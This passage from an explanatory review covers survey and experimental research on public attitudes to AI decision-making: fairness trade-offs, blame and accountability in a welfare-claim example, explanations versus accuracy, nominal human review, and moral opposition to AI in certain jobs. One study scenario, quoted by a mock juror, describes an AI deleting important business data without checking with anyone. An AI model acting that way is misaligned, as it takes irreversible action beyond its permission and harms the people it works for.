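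The preference for human decision-makers is also hard to interpret. It came mainly from people who believed that humans perform better in reality, and they may not have fully trusted the figures they were shown. People may also have assumed that a judge would listen to a defendant's circumstances but an algorithm would not, since the profiles did not include this information.

### When equality is one of the options

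People gave equality more weight when Mourali and colleagues made it explicit. They asked 1,975 US adults to choose between two algorithms for lending, insurance or healthcare. An "equal treatment" algorithm ignored characteristics such as gender and race but made more mistakes about a disadvantaged group. An "equal impact" algorithm removed that disadvantage but was less accurate overall. People chose equal impact in 53.5% of cases. The share was 65% when equal impact was 5 percentage points less accurate, 56% when it was 10 points less accurate and 39% when it was 20 points less accurate. The share also rose from 47% to 61% as the disadvantage under equal treatment grew from 5% to 20%.

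Percentages like these are hard to picture, so the researchers ran a second experiment on bank loans, with 594 people and concrete numbers. In one version, the equal treatment algorithm wrongly refused 5 of every 100 qualified men and 25 of every 100 qualified women, while the equal impact algorithm wrongly refused 15 of every 100 in each group. With equal numbers of qualified men and women, both algorithms would wrongly refuse the same total number of people, so this version tests whether people care how mistakes are shared. Bansak and Paulson's participants seemed to care little about that. Across all versions, an estimated 83% chose equal impact when it lowered accuracy by 2 points, 68% when it lowered it by 5, 38% at 10 and 15% at 15.

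Most people would therefore give up some accuracy for equality, but not much. The two studies' results may differ partly because Mourali and colleagues explicitly named equality and made it the main difference between the options. It may also matter who is harmed by the lost accuracy. In the loan experiment, it mainly reduced the bank's profits, whereas in the bail experiment it meant more victims of crime.

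Americans also disagree about which algorithm is fair. In the larger experiment, Democrats had a 66% chance of choosing equal impact and Republicans a 33% chance. People who put equality or need first were more likely to choose it, and people who believed rewards should match effort and contribution were less likely. If a bank adjusts its lending program to help a disadvantaged group, some customers may therefore see the program as fairer and others as less fair.

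## Threats to accountability

Even a system that treats every group alike will get some cases wrong, and the people affected will want someone to take responsibility. In Eriksson and colleagues' formula, reduced accountability lowered the acceptability of organisational uses of AI but made no measurable difference to personal ones. Someone who gets bad advice from a chatbot can stop using it, but someone whose benefit claim is rejected has to find out who made the decision, why, and how to get it changed.

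### One refused claim

Suppose a school cook applies for help with her rent. Her payday falls just before a weekend, so she receives two wage payments in one month. An AI tool mistakes the total for her normal monthly income, and the welfare office refuses her claim.

Suppose a woman is refused help with her rent because an AI tool recorded her income as twice what it is. She may find nobody to blame, because the office relied on the tool, the supplier says the office chose the settings, and the official who signed the letter never saw her payslips. She also needs somebody to give her reasons. If the letter says only that she doesn't meet the conditions, she can't spot the mistake, but one sentence about her wages would let her do so. Finally, she needs somebody with the power to change the decision, since a helpline worker who can only agree with her won't get her rent paid.

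She may get one of these without the others. The office could explain exactly how it calculated her income and still refuse to review the calculation, or it could pay her after three months without anyone admitting fault.

In *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey of 3,513 UK adults that the Ada Lovelace Institute ran with the Alan Turing Institute in late 2024, respondents picked their concerns about AI in welfare claims from a list. Of these respondents, 52% worried that it would be hard to know who is responsible for a mistake, and 54% worried that it would be hard to understand how the AI reaches decisions. Only 35% thought AI would be less accurate than welfare officers, so some people must worry about accountability without expecting more mistakes. But just 18% had heard of this use of AI before, and the list may have suggested concerns that respondents wouldn't have thought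 of themselves.

### Whom people blame

People blame machines even though a machine can't pay compensation. In the first experiment of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people judged a harm that involved an AI and its user. On average, they rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45.

Studies disagree about whether people blame an AI or a human more for the same error. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, describe a study of bail decisions in which people blamed the two about equally, but conclude that in most research people blame the human more. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* that studies of driving also conflict. Awad and colleagues found that when a human and an automated system shared the driving and both made a mistake, people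 blamed the automated system less than the human. Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more than human drivers in every situation tested.

The shared car is the closest of these cases to a welfare officer who acts on an AI's advice. If people judge the two alike, they will blame the officer more than the tool. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", because the nearest human absorbs the blame for a system they may barely control, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

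In their first experiment, Lima and colleagues tested whether the reason an AI gives for a decision affects blame for it. They told 209 Americans that a company's AI had rejected a job applicant. In different versions, the AI gave no reason, said that the applicant lacked experience, or said that it had rejected her because she was a woman. Compared with giving no reason, citing lack of experience did not change how much people blamed the AI, its developer or the company. The sexist reason increased blame for the developer and the company, but not for the AI.

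In the second experiment, 406 people judged a scenario in which a hospital's AI classed a woman with heart attack symptoms as non-critical. She then either received medication or died. Her death mainly increased blame for the hospital, accounting for about 7% of the variation in that blame, compared with 2% for the AI and the developer. Participants also rated, from 0 to 6, how responsible each was for making sure the decision was correct. The hospital scored 4.71, the developer 4.40 and the AI 3.26. People may therefore blame a machine for an error and still expect an institution to prevent it.

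Nguyen and colleagues studied what happens to blame that an AI can't legally bear. They asked 199 Americans to each act as a juror in two of four stories about accidental harm involving generative AI, such as a scam that used a cloned voice. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the company providing the AI, the user and the AI itself. Of the jurors, 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one story. One juror assigned it 65% of the fault because "it deleted important business data without checking with anyone first", and put no separate blame on the company.

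The jurors were much less inclined to blame AI than participants were in the experiment with 50 people. The jurors could also blame a company, and they had learned legal tests of fault beforehand.

The researchers then told the jurors that an AI can't be legally at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. One juror changed the shares like this:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
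| Before | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| After | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

With the AI removed, the company's share of the blame fell and the victim's more than doubled. If the company had taken over the AI's share, it would have had 55%. In 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, at least part of the AI's share went to the victim or the user. Some of this could be rescaling, since removing the AI's 15% and increasing the other shares proportionally would raise the victim's share from 10% to about 12% (10 ÷ 85). After allowing for rescaling, blame still moved to the victim or the user in 27% of cases.

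Similarly, people who first blame the tool might later decide that the cook should have pointed out the double payment. A law can settle who pays regardless of such intuitions. Nguyen and colleagues note that the European Union applies strict liability, which requires no proof of negligence, to AI products released from 9 December 2026.

Like the studies of outrage at discrimination, these experiments measured reactions to a harm. They show that AI can make people less sure who is responsible, but not how many people reject AI for that reason.

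### Reasons or accuracy

An explanation would help the cook even if nobody took the blame. But the most accurate AI systems are sometimes the hardest to explain, so an office might have to choose between fewer mistakes and clearer explanations. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) examined this choice in seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain.

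Participants rated how important it is to be able to understand an AI's decisions, even if it performs accurately. On a scale from 1 to 5, the median answer was 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures. Whether the AI decided or only advised a human made no clear difference. In samples chosen to resemble the US and British populations, ratings were about 1.5 points higher for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones, and almost 0.6 points higher when the AI allocated something scarce.

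High-stakes uses often also involve scarce resources, so the researchers varied stakes and scarcity separately in an experiment with 84 people, using decisions such as those about vaccines, insurance claims or jobs. Explanations were more important when the stakes were high (*d* = 0.33) and when the resource was scarce (*d* = 0.19). The cook's claim has high stakes, and it also involves a scarce resource if the budget is limited, so people should particularly want an explanation.

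In another study, people rated explanations as more than moderately important at every level of accuracy from 60% to 90%. But they leaned towards accuracy when they had to trade one for the other, using a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one with the opposite qualities. The average answer was about a quarter of a standard deviation from the neutral point, both in a study of 112 people and in one of 1,344.

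High stakes and scarcity strengthened the preference for accuracy over explanations, though they had also made people value explanations more. The effects were very small. In the larger study, where each person saw only one combination of the two, they were 0.06 for stakes and 0.03 for scarcity. The overall preference for accuracy is better established, but the slider may have exaggerated it. An AI that is "not at all accurate" is useless however well it explains itself, and the definition of accuracy mentioned mistakes, which may have made accuracy seem more important.

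The UK survey of late 2024 suggests almost the opposite. When asked about accuracy and explanation in AI decisions, 62% said that an explanation should always accompany a decision, and only 8% put accuracy first. Respondents could also reject the choice, and 37% said that humans rather than computers should make the decisions. The question didn't specify how much accuracy would be lost by requiring an explanation. A claimant who prefers an explanation in principle might change her mind if she learned that it would mean thousands more wrong refusals.

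How much people value explanations may also depend on the setting. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (Van der Veer et al., 2021) describes two citizens' juries in Britain, each with 18 members who deliberated for five days. The jurors preferred accuracy in healthcare, but elsewhere they valued explanations as much as accuracy or more. One reason they gave was that people can learn from explanations and improve their prospects. The cook could do that by sending in her payslips, whereas a patient may care mainly about getting the right diagnosis.

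By late 2024, 40% of UK adults had used large language models such as ChatGPT, but the preference for explanations was much the same as in 2022. These models may complicate this preference, since they can write a fluent reason for almost any decision, whether or not it is the real one. Officials can also avoid responsibility by claiming that a system is complex. Nussberger and colleagues report that when a plan for Covid-19 vaccines put administrators ahead of frontline health workers, officials blamed a "very complex algorithm". The algorithm was a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand.

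### How accountability ranks

*AI ethics by design* (Kieslich, Keller and Starke, 2022) compared accountability with other principles in a conjoint experiment on AI that looks for tax fraud. In March 2021, 1,099 German internet users rated eight versions of such a system from 1 to 7. Ticks and crosses showed which of seven conditions each version met. The table shows how much higher people rated versions that met each condition than versions that did not.

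| Condition | Difference in rating |
|---|---|
| Accountability: the tax authority bears full responsibility for damage from false accusations | 0.80 |
| Fairness: no group is systematically disadvantaged | 0.66 |
| Security: protection against hackers is up to date | 0.66 |
| Privacy: the system uses only the data it needs | 0.66 |
| Accuracy: the system makes almost no errors | 0.64 |
| Explainability: everyone concerned gets an understandable explanation | 0.57 |
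| Machine autonomy: no human supervises the system | 0.32 |

Accountability ranked first by a small margin. It had a narrow meaning here, closer to liability than to giving reasons or correcting mistakes. In earlier research by Donghee Shin and colleagues, accountability mattered less than fairness and transparency for people's satisfaction with algorithms and trust in them. Satisfaction may be more relevant to a service people choose than to a tax investigation.

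The experiment doesn't show whether most people want human supervision. The last row seems to show that they prefer a system without it, and Kieslich, Keller and Starke suggest that people may see such a system as less biased. But this result depends on a single version that had all seven green ticks, including the one for machine autonomy. Its average rating was 5.3 when the published ratings of different groups of participants are combined. The other three unsupervised versions averaged 2.6, compared with 3.0 for the four supervised ones. Even that comparison is unfair, because the supervised versions met three of the other six conditions and these unsupervised ones only two. The ranking of the conditions is unaffected, because the version with seven ticks raises all seven figures equally.

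Participants also differed widely in ways the averages don't show. The biggest group, 31% of participants, cared about all the conditions about equally, while 24% were fairly indifferent to them. One group of 15% cared about accountability, privacy and security, and another 15% cared about accountability, fairness and accuracy. The remaining 14% mainly wanted human control. They gave their lowest rating, 2.82, to the version with seven ticks, which had liability, explanations and near-perfect accuracy but no human control. The biggest group gave the same version 6.34.

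### Whether safeguards raise acceptance

In the German experiment, participants gave much higher ratings when all the safeguards were present than when only some were. The seven incomplete versions, which each met three conditions, had average ratings between 2.6 and 3.1, below the midpoint of 4, while the complete version averaged 5.3. No version met four, five or six conditions, so we can't tell how many safeguards people need before they approve. Participants may have liked the complete version partly because it had no red crosses. Still, a tax authority probably wouldn't gain much approval by adding only an explanation or only a promise to pay for damage.

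Human review can make an algorithm's decisions seem fairer, but the effect depends on the kind of review. In the preprint of *AI-Ethics by Design* (2021), Kieslich, Keller and Starke cite experiments in which people found decisions fairer or more legitimate when a human took part than when an algorithm decided alone. But Newman and colleagues found that giving a team limited power to adjust an algorithm's figures does little to make the result seem fairer.

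Most respondents to the British survey said that laws and procedures for appeal would make them more comfortable with AI. In the first wave, which the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute ran with 4,010 adults in late 2022, 62% chose laws and regulations and 59% chose clear procedures for appealing to a human. Two years later, the figures were 72% and 65%, and 61% wanted information on how AI had made decisions about them. NatCen, the social research organisation whose panel supplied the second sample, says that support for laws was widespread across political orientations.

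The increases of 10 and 6 percentage points are only indicative, because the second survey added Northern Ireland and drew its sample differently. People may also want more protection because they are more worried, rather than because they have gained faith in regulation. The share concerned about AI in welfare decisions rose from 44% to 59% over the same period.

Demand for audits is also strong. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports a poll of 1,928 UK adults by the Ada Lovelace Institute in which 82% supported mandatory safety testing and 89% said that independent regulation is important. Parker works for the institute and argues for stricter rules, and a statement in favour of safety is easy to agree with. But respondents didn't agree with everything, as only 38% thought it important to keep up with other countries on AI even if this meant lighter rules.

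None of these polls measures the effect of an actual safeguard. Someone who says a law would make them more comfortable may still refuse to let AI decide their claim. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, confidence in laws and institutions predicted acceptance more strongly than the benefits people expected, but that is only a correlation. Biały and colleagues note that trust in institutions can substitute for confidence in the AI itself, so a new regulator may reassure only people who already trust regulators. A vignette experiment could measure the effect by varying whether claimants can appeal against a welfare tool's decisions, whether an outside body audits the tool and whether the welfare office must pay for the tool's mistakes.

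### A reviewer in name only

A safeguard can make people more willing to accept a system without making it much more accurate. Suppose the welfare tool wrongly refuses 100 claims a month. An officer reviews each refusal but has two minutes per case and sees little except the tool's decision. If the officer overturns five of the wrong refusals, the other 95 people still get a wrong decision, along with a letter saying that a member of staff has checked it. Some may not appeal because they believe the letter.

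Lima and colleagues cite evidence that people tend to rely too much on algorithms' decisions, particularly when those decisions come with explanations. An explanation meant to help an officer catch an algorithm's mistakes could therefore make the officer more likely to approve them. Sometimes the reviewer never sees the mistake. For example, a recruiter who reads only the applications that a screening program lets through can't notice that it has rejected a good candidate.

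In the UK survey of late 2024, 60% of people worried that welfare officers would rely too heavily on AI instead of their own judgement. Fewer worried about who would be responsible for a mistake. For AI that looks for cancer in scans, 64% worried that doctors would rely on it too heavily. People who want a human involved may therefore want that person to do more than approve the AI's output.

An officer who reviews decisions in name only may also take the blame for errors they had no real chance to catch, while the office that set the two-minute limit avoids it. An office could show whether its reviews work by publishing how many of the tool's refusals its officers overturn and how many of the rest are overturned on appeal. If officers overturn almost none but a large share of appeals succeed, the review is probably missing mistakes.

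## Objections that better performance does not remove

If the welfare tool that misread the school cook's wages stopped making mistakes, some of its critics would accept it, but others would still want an official to decide. Researchers can tell the two groups apart by asking whether they would still object to an AI that was better, safer or cheaper than a person.

The test rules out complaints about quality and price, but an objection that remains may still come from a worry about some other consequence rather than a moral refusal based on a protected value. For example, someone may oppose a flawless translation program because translators would lose their income, and might drop the objection if every translator received a generous pension.

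### The jobs people would keep for humans

Friis and Riley (2025), in *Performance or Principle*, applied the test to 940 occupations, collecting 23,570 ratings from 2,357 US adults sampled with quotas to match the census. According to *Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026), each person read official descriptions of ten random occupations. They said whether AI, given what it can do now, should help workers with the core tasks of the job (augmentation) or take those tasks over completely (automation). They then answered again, imagining an AI that outperformed people at the job for much less money.

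A majority supported automation in 30% of occupations with AI as it was, and in 58% if AI performed better and cost less. These are shares of occupations, not people, so a job with 51% support counts the same as one with 90%.

Friis and Riley also measured moral repugnance, the belief that using AI in a job is inherently wrong however well it performs. Participants answered seven questions about each job, including whether people should keep machines out of it however capable AI gets, and whether they would feel betrayed to discover that someone was using AI in it. The score is the average of the seven answers, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 is neutral.

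| High scores | | Low scores | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | File clerks | 2.17 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges and hearing officers | 5.62 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Athletes | 5.52 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |

About 12% of occupations, or some 113 jobs, count as closed to AI on this measure. A job qualifies only if the whole 95% confidence interval, the range in which its true average plausibly lies, is above 4. This range is wide because each job had only about 25 ratings. If ratings of a job typically differ from its average by 1.8 points, the job needs an average rating above roughly 4.7 to qualify. The 12% therefore includes only the clear cases, and a larger survey might add jobs that scored a little over 4.

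The 58% and the 12% also leave out at least 30% of occupations. In these, no majority wants even the better and cheaper AI to take over, but people don't clearly think it would be wrong. Worry about unemployment may be part of the reason. An AI that does a job better for less money is more likely to put people out of work, so describing it that way removes worries about quality but may increase worries about unemployment.

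People may reject AI in different jobs for different reasons. A robot that outruns every sprinter is not a better athlete in the sense that spectators care about, so better performance would not make it more acceptable. Therapy is less clear. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) reports how Americans rated an AI that gives spiritual guidance and an AI psychologist that is someone's main source of support. Only 33% called the spiritual guidance risky, but 73% called it unnatural, a quality that strongly predicts low acceptability. For the psychologist, 81% called it risky and 42% called it unnatural. Some of the opposition to AI therapists may therefore be fear of harm, which a long record of safe treatment could reduce.

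People also object much more to AI that replaces workers than to AI that helps them. *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, reports 94–96% support for AI as an aid to human work in Friis and Riley's survey. Support that high suggests that many people who want a human therapist would still let the therapist use AI for some tasks. Downes and colleagues found similar distinctions when they asked academics and communications professionals about their own work. One academic would let generative AI pick out key points for a lecture but not write the whole lecture, because "that wouldn't be my contribution". Ratings of whole occupations can't show which tasks within a job people would not give to AI.

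People reject AI in some jobs that it is capable of doing. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* calls these jobs "moral friction zones" and gives school psychologists and fraud examiners as examples. By contrast, people would accept more automation of the work of cashiers and conveyor operators than AI can yet provide.

### Opposition whatever the benefits

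Friis and Riley specified the benefit, but another group of researchers asks people who oppose a practice whether it should be prohibited "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". They use this question to measure consequence insensitivity, and first used it on genetically modified food. *No, psychologists haven’t shown that GMO opponents don’t care about evidence* (2016), a critique of this work, gives the wording.

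Two further statements test for other marks of a protected value, quantity insensitivity and universalism. People show quantity insensitivity if they think allowing a little of something is just as wrong as allowing twice as much. They show universalism if they think it is wrong even in a country where everyone approves of it.

*Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* reports that 64% of a US sample opposed genetic modification, and that 71% of those opponents were consequence insensitive, meaning they opposed it whatever its consequences. *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2025) reports higher shares in representative samples from three countries, totaling 1,599 people. The table also includes the overall level of opposition, taken from the same researchers' 2019 conference presentation, *In Europe and the United States,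 Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*.

| Country | Opposed to genetically engineered food | Consequence insensitive, as a share of opponents | Consequence insensitive, as a share of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 91% | 93.1% | 85% |
| Germany | 83% | 87.4% | 73% |
| United States | 65% | 81.3% | 53% |

Consequence-insensitive opponents were also less willing to eat the food than other opponents, and more willing to campaign against it.

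In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues asked representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Depending on the use, between 6% and 44% opposed it outright. Most opponents objected whatever the risks and benefits, and most also thought the use was equally wrong at any scale and wrong in every society. An earlier version of the paper found that most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for three of the four uses it covered: AI-generated art, AI companionship and legal AI.

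Opponents of AI answer much as opponents of modified food do, but there are fewer of them. If most opponents of the least popular use of AI would ban it whatever the benefits, they make up between 22% and 44% of Americans, compared with 53% for modified food. For the use that only 6% oppose, the share can't be above 6%.

The researchers also analysed American news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found about as much moral language in headlines about AI as in those about genetically modified organisms and vaccines. Moral language rose sharply after the launches of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. These findings show how the press writes about AI but not whether readers agree, since a headline can use moral language simply to report one person's objection.

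### What people say would change their minds

People may express more absolute opposition when asked to agree with a strong statement than when they answer in their own words. In *Why (not) use AI?*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) let participants answer in their own words. They recruited 197 people from an online panel, seeking a mix of ages and ethnic groups. Of these, 100 judged five AIs that would do a human job, such as a lawyer's, and 97 judged five that would help with personal health, such as a nutrition planner.

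For each AI, participants said whether anyone should develop it, then completed one sentence giving their reason and another saying what would change their mind. Based on the average scores, about 84% of answers favoured developing the health AIs and about 59% favoured developing the AIs that would replace workers. Among the job replacements, support ranged from 38% for an elementary school teacher to 52% for a lawyer and 83% for an IT support specialist.

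Mun and colleagues checked a language model against 100 answers that people had sorted, then used it to sort the reasons into two main types. In cost-benefit reasoning, people judge a use of AI by its results, such as wider access to medical advice. In rule-based reasoning, they judge the act itself as right or wrong, as when one participant wrote that having AI try to sell you things "is immoral". Rule-based reasoning accounted for 30% of the reasons for the teacher and 22% for the lawyer, while cost-benefit reasoning accounted for 91% for IT support.

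Other things being equal, people who used rule-based reasoning were about 23 percentage points less likely to favour developing the AI. This doesn't show that the rule led to the verdict, because participants gave their verdict before their reasons, and people who favour a technology naturally mention what it will do for them. Rule-based reasoning also overlaps with reasoning about outcomes. Mun and colleagues cite the comment that "humans need human interactions in order to learn properly" as rule-based, but it is partly a claim about results. A parent who believes it might accept an AI teacher whose pupils learned more.

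When asked what would change their minds about the health AIs, participants most often mentioned how well the system works (53%), for example whether it often misses a diagnosis. For the job replacements, they mentioned effects on society slightly more often than performance (45% and 43%). One participant would turn against an AI lawyer if it put too many human lawyers out of work. Others cared about how people would use the system, and one would accept an AI that interviewed benefit claimants if it only screened applications and didn't decide them. Better performance wouldn't meet either condition, but a rule limiting job losses or the AI's role in decisions might.

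Only 7% of answers fell outside these categories, for instance because the person would not change their mind. The average scores imply that about 283 of the 985 verdicts were against development. Even if all of the roughly 69 answers in that 7% came from opponents, they would make up only about a quarter of the opposing verdicts:

69 ÷ 283 ≈ 24%

That share is far below the majority of opponents whom Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues classed as consequence insensitive. The studies covered different uses, but the form of the question probably matters too. Completing a sentence that begins "should be developed if" prompts people to think of a condition, while responding to a statement about prohibition prompts them to show how strongly they feel. The true share of opponents whom nothing would persuade may lie between the two results.

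### A few closed jobs or a general stance

Friis and Riley conclude that moral objections protect a small, sharply bounded set of jobs. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues conclude that people have a general moral attitude to AI, because a single factor best explained their answers about different uses. The two conclusions sound incompatible, but both could be true. Suppose that three people rate how repugnant it would be for AI to do two jobs:

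| | File clerk | Therapist |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 4 |
| Ben | 2 | 6 |
| Carla | 4 | 7 |
| Average | 2.3 | 5.7 |

Friis and Riley compare the averages in the bottom row, which show one job open to AI and one closed to it. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues compare individuals, and Carla objects more than Ann to AI in both jobs. So a general attitude toward AI can explain who objects most, even though the average level of objection depends on the job.

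The choice of examples also widens the gap. Art, companionship and legal work are controversial uses of AI, whereas Friis and Riley included hundreds of jobs that few people have strong feelings about. Averages can hide absolute opponents too, because a job with a repugnance score of 3 may have a minority who would never let AI do it, outnumbered by people who don't mind.

Each participant in Friis and Riley's study rated ten jobs, so the data could show how general the attitude is. If people who find an AI priest repugnant also find an AI filing clerk more repugnant than the average participant does, they probably object to AI as such. If their scores for the two jobs are unrelated, they object to AI in the priesthood. If people have one general attitude to AI, a scandal over AI companions would be more likely to turn them against AI in other fields.

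### Whether the refusals would last

People who say that no benefit would change their mind have usually not had to turn one down. The dispute over why people oppose genetically modified food is largely about whether to take such answers literally. *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food “Morally Absolutist”?* argues that people oppose the food because they think it is unsafe and doubt its value. *No Absolutism Here* (2016) makes a related point using data from the other side of the dispute, in which perceived harm predicted opposition better than disgust did.

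On this view, someone who agrees to a ban "no matter how minor the risks" may not believe that the risks could be minor. Similarly, a mother who reads about a perfectly safe AI childminder may still picture an unsafe one, and object because she doubts the description rather than on principle. But someone who expects harm may also object on principle, since people who think something is wrong often come to think it harmful as well.

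There is some evidence that people's stated views on AI predict how much they use it. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues invited earlier participants back after 75 and 573 days for a grading task in which using AI would benefit them. People who had scored one standard deviation higher on moralisation, the tendency to see AI as a moral matter, used AI 42% less.

The attitude therefore lasted long enough to predict behaviour more than a year later, and people gave something up for it. However, a protected value implies refusing AI altogether, not just using it less. The link is also a correlation, so people who moralise AI may have used it less partly because they distrusted its grading.

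Other evidence suggests that resistance can soften. Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?* reports a Wharton business school study in which most people preferred not to take ethical advice from a computer, but their attitudes changed once they saw how good the advice could be. But preferring a human adviser is a much milder objection than wanting to ban computer advisers, and people can ignore advice.

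People who reject a technology whatever its benefits may still respond to a moral argument. Inbar and colleagues reported in a 2019 presentation that opposition to engineered food responded specifically to arguments that countered the moral objection. By analogy, someone who thinks an AI judge violates a defendant's dignity might be unmoved by its lower error rate but take seriously the argument that a biased human judge violates that dignity more.

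Chan and Kurtis (2026), in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, registered a more exact test, designed for about 1,500 US adults. Participants consider either AI judges or autonomous weapons, which act either alone or under human oversight. They first choose between the AI and the existing human system when the results are equal. The AI's advantage then rises in steps from 1% to 30% and, for those who still refuse, up to 100%. Participants make these choices separately for performance, equal treatment and cost. The design can distinguish people who want a large improvement from "never-switchers", who reject every offer.

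The design also attaches financial consequences to the answers. Participants can change a $100 donation to a group that campaigns against the technology, but doing so reduces a bonus of $0.75. Since the researchers carry out only one participant's choice, the expected cost of changing the donation is well under a cent. This may show whether people care at all, but not whether they would still refuse the technology if that meant waiting a year for a trial.

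Stated acceptance is open to the same doubt, because it is easier to support automating a stranger's job in a survey than a neighbour's job in practice.

### Bias or moral position

Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found that people who moralise AI typically justify their opposition in practical terms, although most opponents also say that practical facts wouldn't change their view. Researchers who see these refusals as a bias can take this as evidence that the practical reasons are rationalisations of a gut feeling. But a person can have both a principle and practical worries. Someone who opposes the death penalty may cite wrongful executions and still oppose it if courts never made a mistake, without being confused or dishonest.

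People may also refuse an AI because they have a different idea of what counts as better. A father who hears that an AI outperforms childcare workers may think that "performance" leaves out affection, which is what he most wants for his daughter, and so not consider the AI better. Firm rules also have a practical use. People who can't check a company's claims about its AI judge may be safer refusing it outright than reconsidering every time the company announces an improvement.

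However, refusing AI may harm people other than those who object to it. Friis and Riley found that the occupations in which the public resists AI tend to pay more and employ a disproportionate share of White and female workers. Protecting these occupations could therefore reinforce economic and racial inequality, while partly reducing inequality between men and women. The survey also compared AI with a human worker, but some people don't have access to one. One of Mun and colleagues' participants supported an AI teacher because it could reach bedridden children. Refusing an AI therapist for oneself is easier to defend than banning one for people who can't afford a human therapist.

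Indifference to consequences doesn't by itself make a position unreasonable. Most people would reject slavery whatever it did for the economy, and would regard that as a virtue. But absolute opposition can also be unreasonable, as it was when many people opposed marriage between Black and white people. Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), in *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, accepts that absolute opposition to AI could be reasonable, but asks whether it is, given what we know about AI and about how people come to moralise things. The answer may differ between uses. A defendant sentenced by a machine can point to a wrong done to him, because he lost his freedom without any person having to judge him and answer for the decision. It is harder to identify a victim when someone asks an AI for a sermon and finds it comforting.

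## How the task and the setting change the judgement

Most people accept some uses of AI and reject others. The same person may let AI forecast sales, refuse to let it diagnose a mole, and be appalled by the idea of an AI judge. Researchers call such attitudes context-sensitive, which can mean either that the setting changes how risky or beneficial people think a use of AI is, or that it changes how much those risks and benefits count in their judgement.

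### Different ratings or different weights

Suppose a hospital uses one AI to arrange appointments and another to diagnose patients, and people are less willing to accept the diagnostic AI. They may simply think that diagnosis is riskier. If they rate both systems 6 for benefit and give risk a weight of 1, the formula that subtracts weighted risk from benefit gives:

appointments: 6 − (1 × 2) = +4

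diagnosis: 6 − (1 × 5) = +1

Or they may think the two systems equally risky but tolerate less risk when their health is at stake, and so give risk twice the weight for diagnosis:

appointments: 6 − (1 × 3) = +3

diagnosis: 6 − (2 × 3) = 0

Diagnosis scores three points lower under either explanation, so we can't tell from the verdicts alone which one is right. The difference matters to the hospital because patients might come to believe that the diagnostic AI is as safe as the appointment system. They would then accept both equally if only the ratings differ, but would still be warier of the diagnostic AI if the weights differ.

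The setting might change the risks and benefits people perceive, or how much weight they give them. To tell which, researchers need to ask the same questions about several settings, measure perceived risk and benefit separately from whether people accept the use, and test whether one set of weights fits every setting. They could also run an experiment that gives AIs in different settings the same error rate and savings.

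In Bansak and Paulson's experiment on bail and bank loans, each extra percentage point of crime made participants about 1.1 points less likely to choose a decision-maker, while each extra point of loan defaults made them about 4.3 points less likely. This difference doesn't mean that people mind a bad loan more than a crime, because the crime rates ranged over 40 points and the default rates over only 10, and participants may have judged each figure against the others they saw.

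Biały and colleagues conclude from their review of 251 studies that attitudes depend on the domain, but 99 of those studies looked at AI in general. Another 29 covered security, 26 healthcare, 21 public administration and 17 education, with some studies counted more than once. Nearly 60% used surveys, and only about 12% used survey experiments. A comparison between policing and education may therefore rest on different studies, with different questions and participants. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) adds that opinion may have changed between one study and the next.

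Biały and colleagues sort the influences on attitudes into individual ones, such as age and beliefs; contextual ones, such as trust in institutions; and technical ones, such as a system's transparency. They suggest that trust in a diagnostic AI may come partly from trust in the healthcare system. A patient who trusts her hospital may expect its AI to make fewer mistakes, or she may expect just as many but worry less because she thinks the staff would look after her.

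### When people prefer AI to a human

Some studies find that people prefer a human to an AI for the same task (AI aversion), and others find the reverse (AI appreciation). Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, tried to explain the difference with a meta-analysis of 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They proposed that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than humans at the task and that the task doesn't call for personal treatment, meaning attention to what is particular about each individual.

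A group of coders rated each of the 93 kinds of decision in the studies for how capable AI seemed and how much personal treatment was needed. People preferred AI where it seemed more capable than humans and personal treatment seemed unnecessary (average *d* = 0.27), and preferred humans elsewhere (average *d* = −0.50). This means that a randomly chosen response to an AI would be more favourable than a randomly chosen response to a human about 58% of the time in the first case and 36% in the second.

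The table shows the average *d* for each combination in three checks that Qin and colleagues ran on their result. One check leaves out eight extreme effect sizes, another divides the tasks at the median ratings, and the last leaves out studies of below-median quality.

| How people see the task | Example | Without extreme results | Divided at the median | Better studies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
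| AI more capable, personal treatment unnecessary | Forecasting sales | +0.27 | +0.20 | +0.23 |
| AI more capable, personal treatment needed | Diagnosing skin cancer | −0.43 | −0.36 | −0.39 |
| AI less capable, personal treatment needed | Therapy | −0.36 | −0.40 | −0.44 |
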